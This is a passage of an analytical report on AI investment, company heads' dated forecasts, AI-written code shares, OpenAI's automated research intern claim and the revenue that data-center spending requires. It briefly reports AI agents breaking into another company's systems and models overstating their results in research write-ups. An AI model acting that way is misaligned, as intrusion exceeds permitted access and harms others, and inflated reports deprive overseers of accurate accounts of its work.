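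Hardly any of the $50 billion paid for GPT-3 or AlphaFold 2. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded DeepMind internally. Funk reports that DeepMind lost $571 million in 2018, about 1% of what IDC expected customers to spend on AI in 2020. OpenAI's main funding was $1 billion that Microsoft had promised in 2019. The forecasts didn't depend on these results either. PwC and McKinsey made theirs before GPT-3 or AlphaFold 2 existed, and IDC's list of leading uses includes nothing like a program that writes, translates and answers questions. Buyers in 2020 were mostly paying for technology from the previous few years, while a handful of laboratories did the work that would matter most to the next boom for comparatively little money.

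### What became of the drug discovery money

Investors had put $13.8 billion into AI for drugs and related fields by the end of the year, and AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein shapes seemed to justify the investment. But knowing a protein's shape is only an early step in developing a drug. A company still has to find a molecule that attaches to the protein, isn't poisonous, reaches the right part of the body and makes patients better. Most candidates fail in clinical trials, which also take up most of the time. If finding a candidate takes four years and testing it takes eight, an AI program that halves the first stage shortens the whole process only from 12 years to ten. It doesn't improve the odds in the trials unless it also picks better candidates.

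The early results were mixed, with more failures than successes:

- Exscientia, a British company, announced in January 2020 that a drug it had designed with AI would enter human trials, which it described as a first. Its partner dropped the drug, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after the first trial. Exscientia was worth about $2.9 billion when it went public in 2021, and its competitor Recursion agreed to buy it in 2024 for $688 million in shares.
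- Recursion raised $239 million in September 2020 and went public the following April at $18 a share. At the end of 2024 the shares were worth about $7.
- BenevolentAI, also British, used its software in early 2020 to suggest that baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, might help people with COVID-19. It did, and American regulators authorized it for that use in November. But the drug that BenevolentAI had developed itself, for eczema, failed in a trial in 2023, and the company laid off about half its staff.

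Baricitinib was a success, and it came within a year. Most of the value went to patients and to Eli Lilly, which sold the drug. By the end of 2024, regulators had not approved any new drug that one of these companies had discovered with AI. That doesn't yet prove failure, because a drug started in 2020 would normally reach the market around 2030. But the wait has already hurt investors who bought when the shares were first listed.

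### From the peak of 2021 to 2024

Investment kept growing in 2021. Tech Brew's *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021* uses the figure Stanford first reported for private investment. The money went to fewer new companies, 746 in 2021 compared with 1,051 in 2019. Ray Perrault, who worked on Stanford's survey, took the shift to mature firms as a sign that AI was more likely to be put to real use on a large scale.

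Then investment fell for two years, while customers went on spending more:

| Year | Total corporate investment, Stanford's current series ($ billion) | Customers' spending, IDC's editions of the time ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 103.3 | About 44 (implied) |
| 2020 | 221.9 | 50.1 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | – |
| 2022 | 253.3 | About 121 (implied) |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 154 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 235 |

Investment fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023. Disappointment with driverless cars was part of the reason, but interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and investors cut back on startups of all kinds. Those years were not an AI winter, because customers were spending more and interest in AI rose enormously after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot descended from GPT-3, in November 2022.

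IDC's forecast of just over $110 billion for 2024 was much too low by its own later count. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) put that year's growth at 26.9%, which implies that spending had already reached $121 billion in 2022. IDC (2024) then estimated $235 billion for 2024, more than twice the original forecast. Generative AI made up 17.2% of that, or about $40 billion. Without it the total would still have been about $195 billion, so generative AI, which IDC hadn't foreseen, can't account for the whole error.

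Part of the difference probably comes from a change in what IDC counted. The 2020 edition covered 27 uses of AI in 19 industries. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) describes an edition that covered 42 uses in 27 industries, with new definitions. If the whole difference were due to higher spending, spending would have had to grow by more than 50% a year from 2020 to 2022, while IDC had expected about 20%. Some of that growth was surely real, but nobody outside IDC can say how much.

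Whether investors were too optimistic about AI software also depends on whose definition of it one accepts. IDC put software at about 57% of AI spending in 2024, or $134 billion, and expected it to grow by about 34% a year. At that rate it would reach roughly $180 billion in 2025, within the $150 billion to $200 billion that investors had hoped for in 2020. Forrester (2022), even after raising its forecast, expected only $64 billion for 2025, less than half of what investors had hoped for.

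## Dated promises by the leading AI companies, 2023–2026

After ChatGPT's release, the heads of AI companies began predicting dates for much broader achievements than driverless taxis or cancer advice. The most quoted are Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes the Claude models; and Elon Musk, who started xAI in 2023. All three companies needed a great deal of money when the men made these predictions, so none of them was disinterested.

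| Promise | Made | Due | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Not met |
| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Too hedged to count as a miss |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Not met; Anthropic itself came close by May 2026 |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Too hedged to count as a miss |
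| Altman: an AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Too vague to score; met by OpenAI's own later definition |
| Amodei: a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Altman: an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |

### Musk's dates for AI smarter than any human

Musk told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he expected superintelligence in five or six years, which moved the date to 2028 or 2029. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027.

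Musk's 2020 and 2024 forecasts both expired in 2025. He never defined "smarter" or said who would judge it. AI models already knew more facts than any person by then, but being smarter than any single human must at least mean beating the best humans at hard thinking. In July 2025 the best models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but 26 high school students scored higher. The models were also poor at long projects. It would be hard to find an informed person who thought the milestone had been reached by December 31, 2025.

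### Agents that "may" join the workforce

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Because he wrote "may", the forecast doesn't count as a miss. A firm prediction would have been largely wrong, since Stanford HAI found little use of agents that year.

Agents hadn't changed even OpenAI very much. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organization still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. The agents' total running time didn't exceed the researchers' working time until June. If Altman had promised the change outright, and only for OpenAI's own researchers, he would have been about half a year late.

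### Who writes the code

Amodei made his forecast about code on March 10, 2025, in an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, but a photo caption in Fortune (2025) repeated this forecast without the "might".

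He didn't say whose code he meant. Most listeners would have taken it to mean software in general, while the most generous reading limits it to Anthropic's code. He also didn't say how to measure the share, and the choice of measure can change it a lot. Suppose an engineer types 100 lines that go into the company's product, and Claude writes another 100 lines for the product plus 900 lines of scripts that somebody runs once and deletes. Claude has written 50% of the code merged into the shared codebase, but 91% of all the code.

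Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. About seven months after the forecast, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all its code, Amodei said "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated that the share of merged code was more like 50%, with only a minority of teams at 90%, based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. Counting every script that was at all useful would bring the share closer to 90%. Redwood's estimate fits Google's later disclosure that AI's share of its new code was 50% in the fall of 2025, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

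Redwood Research read Amodei as giving the forecast roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months, so it did not consider the miss a terrible error. It was more concerned that Amodei didn't clearly admit the miss, because Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate its progress but also wants the public to trust its warnings about AI.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's work, and other software automatically generated some of the remaining code, so the share written by hand may have been 10% or less. Google had reached 75% by April. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president gave a figure similar to Anthropic's that month, but it included code that AI had "co-authored", a looser standard.

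AI wrote a much smaller share of code outside these companies. DX (2025), which sells tools for measuring software developers' work, found that AI wrote 22% of its customers' code in the last quarter of 2025. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) covers more than 400 companies in spring 2026. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, and EconoTimes reports one by Sonar, which sells software for checking code.

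| Survey | Period | AI's share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 2025 | 42% | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted |
| DX | October–December 2025 | 22% | AI code merged without major human rewrites |
| DX | January–March 2026 | 27.4% | AI code without major human rewrites |
| DX | April–June 2026 | 51.9% | The same |
| JetBrains | 2026 | 47% | AI-generated code |

Sonar's figure is nearly twice DX's for about the same period, probably because "significantly assisted" includes code that people mostly wrote themselves. The near-doubling of DX's figure in one quarter is also hard to interpret because developers estimated their own shares. DX attributes the rise to better models and tools, practice, and employers' orders to use AI. It warns that developers may overstate their AI use if they think it affects how their employer rates them.

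The share is lower still when only visible traces of AI are counted. Amplifying (2026) examined the 600 most recent public pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found signs of an AI agent in 21% of them. That is a minimum, because a programmer can use AI without leaving a sign.

None of these figures comes near 90%, even a year after the deadline, so Amodei's forecast has clearly not come true for the industry as a whole. For Anthropic's merged code, it was far off in September 2025 but right or nearly right eight months later. If the measures are comparable at all, the wider economy reached about 50% two or three quarters after Anthropic and Google did.

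### What a share of code says about productivity

Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought his forecast was wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. He had a point, because in the original interview he said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive in the meantime.

AI's share of code can also rise without people writing any less. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% was 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged in 2024. Some of that 20% was generated automatically or misattributed, so Anthropic's engineers probably aren't typing more than before. But most of the rise in Claude's share came from additional code, and only a small part from Claude doing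 work people had done before.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. DX's data give some reason to doubt that it is as concise, because the median pull request at its customers grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year.

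Anthropic reports lower figures for research than for code. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. To measure this, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the degree of automation.

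### OpenAI's automated research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He described both as company goals and admitted that OpenAI might "totally fail". At the time, the company was planning about $1.4 trillion of computing capacity.

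The word "intern" made the goal vague, since human interns range from useless to brilliant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made it a little more specific. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, the near-term goal was to show that the intern could handle packages of work from start to finish and reliably propose follow-on experiments.

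On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition no longer required the system to propose the next experiment. It also set no minimum success rate, so an agent that completed one such task in 20 could be said to satisfy it.

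#### The evidence

OpenAI's best-known figure is that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that this measures running time, or 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day. Several agents can run at once, so four agents that each work for six hours count as three agent-workdays, even if the researcher throws away everything that three of them produced.

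The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers, or over $150,000 in a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. OpenAI presumably wouldn't pay for this if it didn't help its researchers, but the amount doesn't show how much it helped.

Two other observations are more relevant. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. And they asked colleagues for technical help less often. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This decline is good evidence that agents had taken over a real part of the work, because nobody had been trying to produce it.

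The most direct evidence is how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives newer figures from a report that OpenAI published in November:

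| Time a person would need | Done without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

When OpenAI declared success in September, its agents were probably finishing between an eighth and a third of day-long tasks on their own. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. In the November report, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

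These figures don't refute the claim, because the definition allows for human direction and most interns need some. But a task of four to eight hours is at most a day's work, and the definition includes tasks of a few days. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, so the rate for a three-day task was presumably lower still.

#### Who graded the claim

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the grade, and that nobody outside the company can check the work. This is a serious problem, though OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the intervention rate, which made the achievement look smaller. It also warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its measures of activity. The timing of the definition is the worst part. If OpenAI had published it in October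 2025, with a success rate and a limit on human help, the company could have missed its goal.

METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR had previously found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. The same caution applies to a later Anthropic poll of 130 research staff, whose median respondent reported producing four times as much with Claude as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

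Gear Live suggests judging OpenAI by whether better models arrive faster. That is a sensible check on the agents' value but a poor test of the intern claim, because releases also depend on chips and safety. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems.

In a fairer test, outsiders would choose 100 well-defined research tasks, each lasting two or three days. Researchers would direct the agents but could spend no more than, say, an hour on each task. If independent experts accepted at least half of the results, most people would agree that OpenAI had its intern. On the evidence so far, passing this test is possible but far from certain.

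### Three outside studies of AI research

Three 2026 studies from outside OpenAI tested different parts of the research process and give a better idea of what agents could do than OpenAI's running times do.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the gap between the agents' good engineering and their unacceptable research roughly matches the gap between OpenAI's definition of an intern and its 2028 goal.

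In October the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which set a harder problem. Two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method.

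That comparison is demanding, because a method that becomes known is the best of many attempts by many people, and most human researchers would also fail to match it in a given month. It is also a higher bar than OpenAI's definition, since inventing a method isn't a well-defined task. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is more worrying for the intern claim because a supervisor can work with an intern who often fails, but has to recheck everything from one who reports failures as successes.

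Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, also from October, points the other way. It tested skill at choosing experiments, which people often call research taste and expect AI to learn last. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended research tasks, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend held throughout, the best model in December 2025 was about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

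Anthropic's internal results are similarly mixed. In one project, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. In another test, Anthropic asked its models what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had gone off course. Its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

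The studies disagree less than they seem to. By late 2026 agents could do the engineering, and they could choose experiments very well once somebody had set the problem. They were much weaker at devising new methods and at producing finished results that the relevant experts would accept. This makes OpenAI's intern claim believable for well-specified work with a person checking the results, but gives little support to any claim that the automated researcher has arrived early.

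### What would count as an automated researcher

OpenAI's AI researcher is due by March 2028, and in September 2026 the company reported "strong progress" toward it. It described the goal as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. That wording is loose enough to cause the same dispute again. Anthropic already classes a quarter of its research work as led by Claude under human supervision, so a company that wanted to claim early that it had met such a goal could probably do so.

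Pachocki's 2025 description is a better basis for a test. He spoke of a system that can take on larger projects, from forming hypotheses to running experiments and writing up the results, with limited human supervision. To meet this description, the system should choose its own question within a given research area. Kirgis and colleagues' method would work for judging the projects, though the test would need many more of them. Experts would decide whether to accept each project without knowing whether a person or an AI had done it, and the AI's acceptance rate should be at least as high as that of OpenAI's human researchers. The AI should also sometimes find a training method that human researchers then adopt, which the models in Epoch AI's test couldn't do.

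In the same livestream, Altman said he expected AI to make "small new discoveries" by 2026 and thought "big ones" were possible by 2028. AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, which is ahead of that forecast. But a proof is easier to check than a claim about how to train a model, so success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in AI research.

### What would count as a country of geniuses

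Amodei made his largest forecast in the same interview as the one about code. He said that in two, three or "maybe four years", so by March 2029 at the latest, AI models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take days, weeks or months. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and was 70% or 80% confident of it. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic also expected powerful AI by early 2027, which is only a few months away.

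To meet Amodei's forecast, AI would have to succeed in many fields at once. A fair test might use several hundred projects from science, engineering, law and business, each of which would take a leading expert about three months at a computer. The AI would get the same instructions as the expert and no other help, and judges who didn't know which work was the AI's would have to prefer it at least half the time. The company would also need enough chips to run a very large number of copies, because Amodei forecast a country of geniuses. The test wouldn't include laboratory work, since he excluded the physical world.

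METR estimates the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In the spring of 2026, its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is five doublings longer. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, and at that pace models would reach three-month projects around the end of 2027. At the older pace of seven months, they would get there around March 2029, when Amodei's forecast period ends.

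This makes the forecast less absurd than it sounded, at least for software. But the calculation extends a trend well beyond the range METR could measure without creating new tasks, and it concerns tasks that the model still fails half the time. Musk's latest date for AI smarter than any human, the end of 2027, requires the trend to continue at the faster pace and to apply to all other mental work.

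## The data center spending of 2025 and 2026 and the revenue it needs

The companies behind these forecasts need enormous numbers of chips, and larger companies own many of the ones they use. Four of the biggest owners are Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Together they expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026.

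| Company | Expected for 2026, as of January ($ billion) | As of October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | About 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |

These figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which also calculates that the four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September. That was 84% more than a year earlier and nearly as much as the roughly $250 billion they spent in all of 2024.

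In September 2025, stock analysts expected the four companies and Oracle to spend $495 billion in 2027. A year later they expected $1.13 trillion, according to *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026), a presentation from the investment firm Apollo. Slok and colleagues estimate that hyperscalers' spending will average 1.9% of American GDP from 2022 to 2029, compared with 2.3% for railroads from 1865 to 1890 and 1.1% for telecom networks from 1996 to 2003. The 1.9% figure is rough because it includes three years of forecasts and some of the data centers are abroad.

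Not all of the money is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for only about 65% of the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter. Some of what AWS buys runs ordinary websites and databases.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently the hyperscalers could easily pay for data centers out of what their other businesses earned. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Slok and colleagues find that AI accounts for a growing share of US corporate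 borrowing.

Leases let a company use a data center without paying for its construction. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Other investors put up the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will pay rent from 2028 and 2029. That $33 billion isn't part of Meta's capital expenditure, although Meta will in effect repay it through the rent.

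The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. At the end of September, Alphabet had purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and other obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at its current rate. About $121 billion of this is for Google's cloud, so if Anthropic couldn't pay, Alphabet might have no customer for computers it had already ordered.

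Some suppliers also invest in their customers. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and rent computers to it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, describes a class of non-voting shares held mostly by "strategic business partners". If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a startup, and the startup spends $8 billion of it on the investor's computers, the cloud company reports $8 billion of revenue funded by its own investment. The revenue is real, since the cloud company now owns part of the startup, but it is weak evidence that anybody else wants AI.

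### How much revenue one year's spending needs

Equipment pays for itself if it earns back its cost, plus a return, before it wears out. The calculation is the same as for a mortgage with equal payments. A $100 machine that lasts two years has to earn $57.62 at the end of each year to give its buyer a 10% return. The first year's earnings cover $10 of return and $47.62 of the cost. The second year's cover the remaining $52.38 and a 10% return on it.

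To recover an outlay K with a return r over a life of n years, companies must earn K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) a year after paying for electricity, staff and repairs. For an outlay of $730 billion, a 10% return and a five-year life, that is about $193 billion a year. If these running costs take half of revenue, the equipment bought in 2026 has to bring in about $385 billion a year for five years. Alphabet's total revenue is about $500 billion a year.

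The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 385 |
| The equipment lasts ten years | 238 |
| Investors require a 15% return | 436 |
| Only 30% of revenue is left after running costs | 642 |
| 35% of Amazon's outlay is left out as unrelated to the cloud | 345 |
| Revenue starts two years late | 710, for three years |

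How long the equipment lasts is one of the most disputed assumptions. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which it depreciates over six years. The rest goes to data centers, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years. If all four companies had this mix and the buildings lasted 20 years, the revenue needed would be $278 billion. But six years is an accounting estimate. If a new chip does the same work with a third of the electricity, owners of old chips will have to cut their prices, even though the old chips still run.

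A delay raises the revenue owners need each year even more than poor margins do. If customers take two years longer than expected to find uses for the computers, owners have only three years left to recover the cost and need 84% more revenue in each of those years. A missed deadline therefore matters more for chips than for railroads, whose owners could wait for towns to grow along the line.

These figures cover only one year's spending. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year, they would eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use and need about $1.9 trillion a year in revenue.

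The revenue doesn't have to come from selling AI. Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, and if that makes the advertisements more effective, the extra income counts. So does income that a company would have lost without AI. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and some investors fear that people are asking chatbots instead. If Alphabet's own chatbot keeps those people, the spending has been useful, even though it may not have increased Alphabet's income.

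### Published estimates

The consultancy Bain estimates that the industry will need much more, $6 trillion a year in revenue by 2031, when annual spending on AI infrastructure may reach $1.5 trillion, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). That is four times the spending, so Bain may have assumed that companies can't put more than about a quarter of their revenue into infrastructure for long. With spending of $1.5 trillion a year for five years, the formula above gives about $4 trillion if the industry keeps half of its revenue after running costs, and about $6 trillion if it keeps a third.

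McGeever (2026) explains in *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In* that the $6 trillion is a requirement, not a forecast. Bain expects currently identifiable uses to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year, so at least $4.2 trillion would have to come from new products, robots, autonomous systems and other applications.

EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes a Columbia Business School model that covers only the United States. In its central scenario, companies invest nearly $9 trillion from 2025 through 2032, allowing for canceled and scaled-back projects, and the resulting data centers would need $3.55 trillion a year in revenue. If all the equipment were in use at once, the formula would give $4.7 trillion with a five-year life and $2.9 trillion with a ten-year life, and Columbia's figure falls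 between the two.

Gartner calculates that data centers need to bring in a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 and expects them to bring in no more than $3.6 trillion, or 42% of that (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Equipment bought in 2029 will still be earning money in 2033, so some of the gap could close after 2030, unless Gartner has already allowed for that later revenue.

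The three estimates cover different places and periods, so they can't be compared directly. But Bain and Gartner both expect the uses of AI known today to bring in less than half the revenue the industry needs. Investors are therefore betting mostly on products that don't exist yet, or on existing products selling far better than these analysts expect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Revenue grew rapidly at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The OpenAI figures in this table come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and most of the Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

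| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | –$10.9 billion | About $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | –109% | 15% |

"Adjusted" figures leave out some costs. OpenAI's adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's excludes share-based pay and $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came from a change in the estimated value of notes and other financing instruments, mostly because the company had become more valuable.

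The two revenue figures aren't quite comparable. When a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the whole sale, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. The difference caused some embarrassment in the fall. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had told investors its revenue was running at about $70 billion a year, and a month later gave a figure of about $50 billion. Axios reported that the higher number had included partners' sales in full. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although the company says it is growing rapidly.

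Together the two companies took in $27 billion in the quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. That is 28% of the $385 billion in annual revenue that the four hyperscalers' 2026 equipment requires. If both companies kept growing by almost 50% a quarter, their combined revenue would pass that annual rate by the third quarter of 2027. But Anthropic's growth had already slowed from 144% to 47% in one quarter, and by late 2027 the equipment bought that year would require additional revenue.

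Competition also makes it harder to turn usage into revenue. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI's recent growth depended partly on what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts.

### Cloud revenue and the same dollar twice

The hyperscalers have AI customers besides OpenAI and Anthropic, so cloud revenue gives a broader picture. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars of yearly revenue within five to ten years.

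Adding cloud revenue to the AI companies' revenue would count many dollars twice. The research firm Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, so it spent about $58 of every $100 it received on them. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic passes $58 to a cloud company, Anthropic and the cloud company together report $158 of revenue, but only the bank's $100 can pay for the data center, the chips and everybody's salaries.

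In the third quarter, OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar it received from customers, even excluding share-based pay. The other $1.09 came from investors, as either new money or money they had put in earlier, and a large part of it presumably went to cloud companies. Some of the growth in cloud revenue therefore comes from investors funding AI companies rather than from customers paying for AI. Makers of Lisp machines depended on outside funding in the same way in the 1980s, when DARPA's money paid for many of their customers' purchases.

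Anthropic depends on investors much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. But it depends heavily on large customers. About 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year accounted for 74% of its revenue over the previous twelve months. If those companies find that AI isn't worth the money, they could cut back quickly.

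### Whether the customers are making money

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, has found no sign that AI is raising profits outside the tech sector. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, from October 2026, compares the seven largest American technology companies with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The seven had profit margins approaching 30%, and the others had margins close to 10%, according to Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that, by Slok's figures, the margins of the seven rose from about 15% in early 2023 to 25% in early 2026, while those of the others stayed around 10%.

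No industry among the 493 is an obvious winner. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) finds that margins have stayed near 6% in consumer staples and 8% in other consumer goods and services, while health care margins have halved since 2015. Stock analysts don't expect a change soon. Their earnings forecasts for the 493 have barely moved since April 2025, according to Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech*.

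Profit margins are a crude measure of AI's benefits, though. If a company with $10 billion of revenue and a 10% margin spends $20 million on AI and saves $60 million, its margin rises only to 10.4%, even though it saved three times what it spent. A small increase in wages or tariffs would hide that gain. If its competitors save as much and they all cut prices, the margin won't rise at all, and the benefit will go to their customers. Apollo's comparison also can't show what margins would have been without AI. It is weak evidence that AI is a bad purchase at today's prices, but good evidence that AI isn't yet producing gains large enough to support trillions of dollars of spending.

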